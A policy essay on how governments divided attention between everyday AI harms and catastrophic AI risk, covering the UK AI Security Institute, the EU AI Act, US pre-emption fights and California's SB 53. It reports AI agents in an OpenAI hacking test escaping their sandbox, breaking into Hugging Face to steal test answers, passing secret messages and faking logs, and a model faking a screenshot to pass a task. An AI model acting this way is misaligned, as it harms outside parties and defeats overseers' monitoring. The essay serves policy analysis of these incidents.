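The UK founded its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described a remit that ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The founding paper, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), planned tests of advanced models in four areas: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and manipulation.

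On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

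The institute thus gave up its work on discrimination but took on more work on other everyday harms, such as fraud and child abuse images, which had become security issues. By July 2025 it was advertising for someone to lead its work on criminal misuse, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

It also kept loss of control, despite a name that suggests a concern with hostile people. Kyle told a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" (Kyle (2025)). After the change, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk:

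- cyber misuse;
- dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology;
- criminal misuse;
- autonomous systems;
- societal resilience;
- human influence.

The autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The last two areas on the list continue part of the earlier work on society, including manipulation, but the list leaves out bias and privacy.

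Critics objected to the loss of the focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle replied that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's remit certainly changed, but both men may have been right about its staff's work. The 2023 paper shows that the institute intended to test models for bias, but there seem to be no published figures on how many staff ever did so.

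### Who took over the work on bias

Kyle said other parts of his department were dealing with bias, citing a general programme of work on checking AI systems and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The competition began in 2023, so it did not replace anything the institute gave up in 2025. It provided just over £465,000 in total (UK government, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2025). The AI Security Institute, with a budget of £66 million a year, spends about that much in two and a half days. One of the institute's grant programmes, for research on AI security, had £5 million to award (UK government).

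The department had also just closed its specialist unit for this kind of work. In the founding paper, the institute's tests for social harms were expected to build on the work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In January 2025 the department merged that unit into the Government Digital Service and a unit promoting AI's economic opportunities (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*, 2025). A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the closed unit's main work continued in other teams (Murray, 2025).

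Fairness research in Britain still has other sources of money. The largest may be RAi UK, a responsible AI programme with £35 million of public research funding, although its subject is much broader than fairness. Two public bodies that could have examined bias no longer had it as a main purpose, but no published budget shows money moving from fairness to security.

### The October 2026 budget

More recent British money has gone mostly to security. On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave these figures:

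| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute, additional funding | £120 million |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Research on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year |

According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), the first four items total £415 million, two-thirds of the £621 million that the Treasury itemised in the package. The extra money for the institute is nearly twice its yearly budget.

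Not all of the £415 million should be counted as spending against AI catastrophe. The cyber programmes should also help against ordinary criminals. The biosecurity initiative includes £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, which could be just as useful in a natural epidemic. Its new laboratory will mainly use AI to detect biological threats, whether or not AI helped to create them. These are shared capacities, like the laboratories that American states built with bioterrorism grants.

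The government also funded research on jobs, citing workers' worries about AI replacing them. The amount is small compared with the funding for the security programmes, but the Treasury stated it per year and the others as lump sums, so nobody can calculate a fair ratio from the announcement.

Under the package, OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This gives both a stake in a programme that relies on their products, much as Emergent had a stake in anthrax vaccine, though the AI companies have many other customers.

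### The American centre

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both catastrophic and everyday harms. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and directed agencies to act on discrimination and on AI's effects on workers. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended both sets of instructions at once.

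The US AI Safety Institute remained open for a few more months. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Congress had allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, a small fraction of the British budget. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside partners. NIST added a priority on reducing "ideological bias" and removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from partners, so catastrophic risk and fairness both became lower priorities, at least on paper.

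In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate stressed "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The center would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and resist what the administration saw as burdensome regulation abroad.

Loss of control was not among the examples, but the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still recommended a government research programme on understanding how models work and on controlling them. The same plan told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risks. It thus kept security on the agenda while dropping fairness. But the administration's hostility to diversity programmes extended well beyond AI, so competition from security is unlikely to explain the change.

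### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Its scope moved in the opposite direction to the summits'. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the environment as well as weapons and loss of control. The February 2026 edition limited itself to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities and had eight risk sections in three groups:

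- malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control;
- systemic risks: effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

In the 2026 report, bias and privacy no longer had their own sections. The report still covered jobs, as well as fraud and sexual deepfakes, which it placed under criminal content. It has no programme money to distribute, but its writers have limited time, and they spent less of it than before on discrimination and more on a shorter list of risks.

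### European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with both kinds of harm but has separate rules for each. One set covers "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. These rules are mostly about discrimination and other everyday harms, though they also cover safety in critical infrastructure. Another set covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have to test these models, reduce their risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

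Because the two sets of duties were separate, legislators could delay one without changing the other. The systemic-risk duties began to apply in August 2025, and the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Job applicants therefore have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against unfair rejection by hiring programs.

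The European Commission's main reasons for the delay were that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules. Nothing suggests that it postponed the duties so that officials could work on catastrophic risks.

The same amendment gave victims of sexual deepfakes more protection by banning AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused an international scandal by producing sexualised images of women and children. The scandal was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, with identifiable victims and a simple remedy. Discrimination by hiring software is harder to see, because rejected applicants rarely find out how the software judged them.

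Everyday and catastrophic harms competed more directly for a place in the Act's systemic-risk rules. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on fundamental rights. Experts drafting a code of practice for developers at first put large-scale discrimination on the list of risks that every signatory would have to assess. In the third draft, in March 2025, they moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final code, published that July, kept loss of control among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but an assessment of discrimination is no longer guaranteed.

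### What American pre-emption proposals would spare

In the United States, states write most new AI rules, and Congress can override them, a power called pre-emption. The exemptions in a pre-emption proposal therefore show which harms its sponsors are unwilling to leave to lighter federal rules, or which state laws they consider too politically risky to override.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. It made no specific exception for child safety or catastrophic risk. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then negotiated a five-year moratorium that would have exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name or likeness, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn represents Tennessee, whose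 musicians wanted protection from AI imitations of their voices. She later withdrew her support for the compromise, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That December, Trump returned to the idea in an executive order. He told his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules that conflicted with his policy. The draft was to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. He also criticised Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. The order could not itself repeal state AI laws, but it set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court.

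Neither the Senate compromise nor the order specifically exempted laws on discrimination or laws on catastrophe, such as California's requirement that large developers report critical safety incidents. If Congress had passed either version, the United States could have lost its main legal protections against both harms while keeping those for child safety. Meanwhile, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including sexual deepfakes, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request.

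### Which harms gained and which lost

The record looks different if everyday harms are separated:

| Harm | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and cyber threats | British money in 2026, priority at the British and American bodies, EU duties | Thresholds planned at Seoul |
| Loss of human control | British research teams, EU duties | Thresholds planned at Seoul, US reporting rules |
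| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse | EU ban, US criminal law, British misuse team, exemptions from pre-emption | No clear loss |
| Discrimination and bias | Small British grants | Place in British and American mandates, 16 months under EU law, guaranteed place in the EU code |
| Effects on jobs | £10 million a year for British research | Biden's instructions to US agencies |

Discrimination lost priority most consistently, on both sides of the Atlantic and under governments that disagreed about much else. The harms that gained priority were ones that police or security agencies already considered their responsibility. A minister can assign child abuse images to the Home Office and biological weapons to the defence ministry's scientists, but no comparable agency with money and political weight is responsible for discrimination. This pattern fits the sponsorship explanation better than the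 idea of a contest between present and future harms.

The British institute's new remit, the EU code and the American action plan are the three changes that come closest to displacement, because each gave priority to severe risks and removed or demoted fairness in the same document. There is no published figure for money or staff moving from fairness to severe risks in any of them. The EU code is the best evidence of a transfer, because its drafters were choosing which risks to put on one short mandatory list. Even there, discrimination might have stayed on the list without displacing loss of control, since nothing in the Act limited the list to four risks.

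## The shared-capacity argument for treating AI risks together

Discrimination and loss of control competed for places on the EU's short list of mandatory risks, but they don't have to compete for everything. An evaluator can test a model for bias one month and for its ability to plan a cyberattack the next. The main practical case for bundling relies on this kind of sharing and has three premises:

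- The same evaluators, incident reports, audits, liability rules and emergency offices are useful against both small and large AI harms.
- Small harms happen often, so they keep these people and institutions funded and in practice. A catastrophe may never happen, or may happen only once.
- Skills and institutions that develop by dealing with small harms would still work in a catastrophe.

If all three premises are true, a government that deals with everyday AI harms is also protecting people against AI catastrophe, and has a good reason to put both on one agenda. The argument resembles Quarantelli's case for generic planning, but he doubted that routine emergencies are good practice for the largest ones, which counts against the third premise.

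### Where the argument comes from

Researchers have debated whether to separate AI's present problems from its future ones for at least a decade. Kate Crawford of Microsoft called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016) quoted her in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists while making an early case for tackling present and future problems together. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to see problems such as privacy and bias as disconnected from the risks of superhuman AI.

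In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way for the two groups of researchers to cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where judges may agree on a ruling but not on the theory behind it. In AI policy, one person might support independent audits because of discrimination and another because of loss of control, but they could still agree on the same audit law. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stix and Maas also thought that the disagreements don't divide neatly into two camps. Their proposal covers only selected projects that help both sides, so it is a better argument for sharing an audit law than for sharing a whole budget.

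Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, warned that if the dispute between people focused on short-term risks and those focused on long-term risks continued, society might manage neither. They wanted people to separate the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk. Their warning is a reason to end the dispute, but the two groups could do that and still work in separate institutions.

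Sepasspour (2023) makes the clearest link to emergency management in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*. He argued that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and advanced technologies share drivers, such as geopolitical competition, and present similar challenges to policymakers. Because his argument is about combining catastrophes, it would put AI catastrophe in the same office as nuclear war and pandemics, but it gives little reason to add hiring discrimination or deepfakes.

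Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, which mostly works on everyday harms. They took long-term risks seriously but wanted policymakers to concentrate on accountability instead of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence. A supporter of the shared-capacity argument could accept much of this, since rules that make companies answer for their systems may work against both kinds of harm. The two sides would still disagree about measures useful only against catastrophe, such as a limit on how powerful new models can be.

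### How far each capability carries over

The table gives a rough judgement of how far work on everyday harms would help against catastrophe. Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who steals them can run the model. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

| Capability | What work on everyday harms provides | What catastrophe requires in addition | Help against catastrophe |
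|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reporting channels, staff who can sort and investigate reports | Reports of near misses inside companies, before anyone is hurt | Moderate |
| Model evaluation | Evaluators, computing power, access to models | Tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and deception, in secure settings | Moderate |
| Security of model weights | Ordinary defences against criminals and careless staff | Defences against foreign intelligence services and against the model itself | Small to moderate |
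| Auditing | Independent auditors, rules on access and conflicts of interest | Access to unreleased models, rarer technical skills | Moderate |
| Emergency response | Hospitals, police, repair crews, cybersecurity teams | Ability to find and shut down a model, perhaps in several countries | Large for the damage, small for the cause |
| Alignment research | Many cheap examples of models that cheat or mislead | Methods that still work when people can't check what the model has done | Moderate, but uncertain |
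| Limits on development | Some experience of enforcing rules on AI companies | Legal power to slow or stop the training of more powerful models | Small |

Alignment research is the most interesting case because trivial failures can be informative about larger risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, asked one model to update a web app, and the model took a screenshot of a fake version instead. That harmed nobody, but a tendency to cheat on tasks could become dangerous in a more capable system. A company that fixes the problem because customers complain may also reduce the larger risk. But the fix may instead teach the model to cheat in ways customers don't notice, which would leave the larger risk in place.

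Evaluators who know how to get access to a model and run thousands of tests can reuse those skills across different AI risks, but a test for bias won't show whether the same model can help someone make a nerve agent. Testing for dangerous abilities can also be hazardous, because evaluators may have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

Everyday harms give companies little reason to guard model weights. Most people who make deepfakes or commit fraud with AI use publicly available products, so they don't need to steal anything. Companies protect their weights as trade secrets, but a company might reasonably decide it can't afford to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

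The overlap is smallest for limits on AI development. A ban on nudification apps restricts one use of AI and leaves companies free to train stronger models. Even a strict law on deepfakes, AI hiring tools and chatbots for children would not give any official the power to stop a training run.

Liability rules for small harms only partly help with large ones. A company that has to pay for small harms has a reason to improve its safeguards, and some of those improvements would also reduce the risk of a large one. But no company can pay for damage that greatly exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the worst outcomes least. To prevent those, a regulator or an insurer would have to act before the harm occurs.

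### What SB 53 requires

California provides a test of the argument because its legislature chose an existing all-hazards agency to receive reports of severe AI incidents. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in 2026, sends the reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes. An earlier draft of the law would have sent the reports to the Attorney General. That draft also set a higher threshold for catastrophe, at 100 deaths instead of 50, according to a California State Assembly analysis from July 2025.

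SB 53 added little to Cal OES's broad workload. Cal OES (2025) listed it among the year's new laws, alongside bills on wildfires, drinking water and public alerts. The office placed the reporting portal in its existing cybersecurity centre (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), so the state did not have to create an AI agency, the saving that all-hazards planners look for.

The law applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets these reporting rules:

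| Who reports | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer above the training threshold | A "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Any developer above the training threshold | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
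| Members of the public | A critical safety incident | Voluntary |

The larger developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

A critical safety incident is any of four things:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
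- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

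An incident report can be very short. It has to include the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

### The Hugging Face breach

The law did not lead to a report on the first disclosed attack of this kind. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could hack. It had confined them to an isolated computing environment without internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack.

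Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had explained in July why it might not. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, in most cases death or injury, and nobody had been hurt. The fourth requires deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that a break-in with limited damage met that test. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

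When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the deception much clearer, but an official would still have to judge whether the event showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that officials often can't make that judgement without the details a report is supposed to provide.

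The voluntary investigation was also a limited substitute for a legal duty. OpenAI restricted it to 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems, and these cases also fell outside SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first official summary of them is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

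Ordinary institutions did better. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, whose office handles many kinds of harm, opened an investigation in September. He then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By mid-November he had sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). This supports the premise that general security teams and law enforcement are useful against new AI threats, at least when the damage is small.

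SB 53 is weak evidence for bundling because it sends AI incident reports to an existing emergency office without giving that office the experience that frequent small harms are supposed to provide. Cal OES deals with fires every year, but the law's definition excludes nearly every AI incident that would give its staff practice. They could go years without reading a report and then receive their first one after 50 people have died. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow scope by saying that SB 53 was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

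Sending every AI complaint to Cal OES would be a poor remedy. Its staff would learn little about a model escaping from a test by reading thousands of reports of deepfakes and biased hiring software, and they might miss a report that described such an escape. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report events that change what is known about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face breach did little harm, but the same kind of failure could cause a catastrophe, so the breach was more useful for preparation than a far more costly fraud committed by ordinary criminals.

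OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to consider adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition (State of California, 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26*).

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still considered SB 53 a critical first step, whose main purpose was to produce evidence for later laws. They also thought California had to get enough information about serious incidents and strengthen its capacity for evaluation. As a source of evidence, the law was disappointing in its first year, since the evidence that moved legislators came from voluntary disclosures and the press.

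Information can also fail to spread within the government. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. It has no similar provision for the summaries of risk from internal use, and requires the office to restrict them to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena criticised such limits because the federal government usually leads on national security. Secrecy protects companies and may prevent misuse, but information held in one office may not reach the people who need it, as with FEMA's damage model in Hurricane Andrew.

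### Emergency plans for severe AI incidents

Most emergency planning for AI deals either with the damage an AI system might cause or with stopping the system. An existing all-hazards office can easily take on planning for the damage. California law already requires Cal OES to analyse, as appropriate, how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including "mass casualty events" (Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65*). The office's cybersecurity centre must produce a document on AI cybersecurity collaboration by January 1, 2027, according to Counsel Stack.

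In August 2026 California announced a programme to help agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators use AI to detect and respond to cyberattacks (Governor of California (2026)). If an attack shuts down a water system, the repair crews need much the same skills whether a criminal or an escaped model carried it out. Those skills are shared capacity in the strict sense, and everyday cybercrime will keep them in use.

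The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gave the federal government a broader basis for planning by requiring DHS and FEMA to coordinate an assessment of the largest threats to humanity. RAND (2024) published the assessment, which covers AI together with asteroids, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its scope is close to Sepasspour's version of all-hazards planning, since every threat it covers is a potential catastrophe.

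Stopping a dangerous system requires more specific preparation. Newsom's September order asked for advice on requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and having independent organisations check regularly that it works. The experts' recommendations came out on November 18, after what Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, described as high-profile attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

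- the state would set minimum standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models;
- the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

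These are recommendations for future legislation. Two revive ideas from SB 1047, a 2024 bill Newsom vetoed that would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch.

A shutdown order to a company can't stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere or whose weights anyone can download. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, acknowledged that countless open models were already available, many from overseas. Officials would also need to know which hospitals, banks and utilities depended on a model before switching it off. An all-hazards office is well placed to collect that information, but it would need AI specialists to judge whether a shutdown was necessary.

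Regular tests of the kill switch would weaken one part of the case for bundling. If companies and officials can practise a shutdown every few months, they don't need to handle everyday harms regularly to stay prepared. Firefighters and soldiers also train for events they hope never to face. But drills cost money, and agencies may cut them, as FEMA did before Katrina. So frequent small harms may matter more for keeping politicians interested than for keeping staff in practice.

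### Catastrophes that leave no time to respond

Critics of the shared-capacity argument can accept that different threats draw on the same response capacity and still reject the conclusion. Threats overlap most in response and least in prevention, as GAO found for terrorism and natural disasters in 2005. Some AI catastrophes may also leave nobody able to respond. Hospitals could still treat patients during an engineered pandemic, but if people permanently lost control of AI systems, there might be no recovery phase. A government that had built excellent emergency offices could therefore still lack the means to prevent such a loss of control.

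An invented example shows why this objection is serious even if most catastrophes are slow. Suppose AI catastrophe costs 100 expected deaths a year, and a government has $10 million to spend. Shared response capacity would prevent 20 percent of the deaths in slow catastrophes, which give responders time to act, and none in fast ones. A prevention programme would cut the chance of every catastrophe by 5 percent, which averts 5 expected deaths. The response option is better if slow catastrophes account for more than a quarter of expected deaths:

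| Share of expected deaths from slow catastrophes | Averted by shared response | Averted by prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 5 |
| 8% | 1.6 | 5 |

Now suppose that nine out of ten catastrophes are slow, but that the fast one kills 100 times as many people as each of the others. Slow catastrophes then account for only 9 of every 109 deaths, or about 8 percent, and prevention is three times as cost-effective as response. Responders could be useful in nearly every AI catastrophe and still have little effect on the total harm. The example leaves out the everyday harms that the same responders would reduce. Reducing those harms could justify the responders' cost, but it wouldn't make them better protection against the worst cases.

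Supporters can reply that the line between response and prevention is less clear for AI than for earthquakes. Nobody can interrupt an earthquake, but a company that notices an agent breaking out of a test can stop it before it does more damage and then redesign the next test. Responding to a small failure is therefore also a way of preventing a large one. The Hugging Face breach also aided prevention politically, since within four months it had helped get a cap on recursive self-improvement onto California's agenda. The cap has the least overlap of any capability in the table, but a small harm still created support for it.

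Catastrophes may also develop more slowly than the objection assumes. Newsom's order refers to agents that had worked "undetected for months" to hack other companies. A longer build-up gives people more chances to intervene, if someone is watching and can recognise what they see. Audits and incident reports might provide early warning, even if hospitals and fire crews could do little once the catastrophe began.

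The reply is convincing for failures that leave evidence while they are still small. It is weaker for a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, or one that hides what it does, as the agents in the OpenAI test did when they faked their logs. Experience with everyday harms would help little in those cases, because most fraud and discrimination involves systems that aren't trying to deceive the people who monitor them. Protection would depend on threat-specific work, such as tests for deception and limits on internal use, and a government would have to fund that work even if its shared institutions were excellent.

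## Whether bundling AI risks would repeat the misallocation

The earlier cases suggest opposite forecasts of how a shared AI agenda would divide its money, depending on which older threat AI catastrophe resembles.

### Two readings of the precedents

AI catastrophe may take up most of any shared AI risk agenda, as terrorism did in emergency planning after 2001. It frightens people, and the sponsors of work to prevent it include security agencies, wealthy donors and some AI companies. If catastrophe does dominate, victims of fraud or biased hiring software will lose out, as hurricane planners did. New money would go mainly to countering weapons and cyberattacks and to controlling advanced models. Officials concerned with other harms would have to show that their work also helped prevent catastrophe, much as cities used terrorism grants to buy radios. The imbalance could last for decades if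 a law protected it.

AI catastrophe may instead resemble a pandemic before 2020. Experts had foreseen one and governments had listed it in their risk registers, but voters remembered few recent victims. If so, catastrophe would stay in official plans while the money went to harms that have victims, such as sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren. Legislators would act on those harms first, leave duties about catastrophe voluntary or unfunded, and provide large sums only after a disaster.

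The best test would be a year with a scandal over an everyday AI harm and no AI disaster. If AI catastrophe is like terrorism, funding to prepare for it should hold up in such a year. If it is like a pandemic, officials would be expected to postpone preparations, as British officials did with pandemic planning while they prepared for a no-deal Brexit.

The record since 2023 partly fits both readings, because "AI catastrophe" covers threats with very different institutional backing. Security agencies already see countering biological weapons and cyberattacks as their job, and the British government gave large sums to work on both in October 2026. No comparable agency is responsible for limiting how powerful models become, and the next summit's declaration omitted the thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. Under a shared agenda, governments could therefore spend heavily on AI catastrophe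 and still neglect some of the threats it covers, much as the Strategic National Stockpile neglected masks.

Both sides can also lose at once, as happened when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and neither reading allows for this. A shared agenda may win more supporters, but it also lets opponents attack all of it at once.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows when people who care most about catastrophe should accept a small share of a larger effort. Suppose a separate effort has 100 units of money and staff, all for catastrophe. A bundled effort attracts more supporters and has 400 units, but reserves only 10 percent for catastrophe. The other 360 units go to everyday harms, and some fraction of that work, the overlap, also helps against catastrophe.

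If the overlap is 30 percent, catastrophe gets the 40 reserved units plus 108 of the other 360, for a total of 148, and bundling is better. If the overlap is 5 percent, catastrophe gets only 58. The two arrangements are equal when the overlap is about 17 percent, which is enough to supply the missing 60 units from the 360.

In general, if the bundled budget is *B*, the reserved share is *r* and the overlap is *s*, catastrophe gets *rB* + *s*(1 − *r*)*B*. The table shows what happens as the reserved share falls:

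| Reserved share | Units for catastrophe at 30% overlap | At 20% overlap | At 5% overlap | Break-even overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 148 | 112 | 58 | 17% |
| 5% | 134 | 96 | 39 | 21% |
| 0% | 120 | 80 | 20 | 25% |

With an overlap of 30 percent, bundling is still better after the reserve has gone, but with 20 percent it becomes worse once the reserve drops below 6.25 percent. If the reserve shrank by one percentage point a year, it would fall below that level in four years. People who joined the coalition on favorable terms could therefore regret it within one election cycle, unless a law fixed the reserve as firmly as Congress fixed the purpose of the terrorism grants.

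The reserve could also grow. If security agencies increased it to 60 percent, as the terrorism reading predicts, 160 units would be left for everyday harms. Advocates for reducing those harms would have to ask whether they could have raised more on their own.

The calculation favors bundling by assuming that nobody would work on everyday harms without it. Suppose a separate effort on everyday harms would have had 300 units. At 30 percent overlap, 90 of those units would also help against catastrophe, bringing its total to 190, compared with 148 under the bundle. With the same total budget, bundling just moves 60 units from catastrophe to other harms. At 30 percent overlap, bundling is better for catastrophe only if separate spending on everyday harms would have been below 160 units.

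So the case for bundling depends less on overlap than on whether a broad coalition wins more money, as Quarantelli expected it would for disasters. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI. The model also treats all units as equally useful, although the overlap is much larger for emergency response than for limits on development. A bundle could pass the break-even point and still leave almost no money for those limits.

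### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

People concerned about AI's present harms have mostly worried that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from them. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a view that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A committee of the British House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and thought they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule catastrophe out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and also argues that wealthy groups in the global North treat existential risk as the most important kind while ignoring people who are already suffering elsewhere. Rushton made much the same complaint about global health security.

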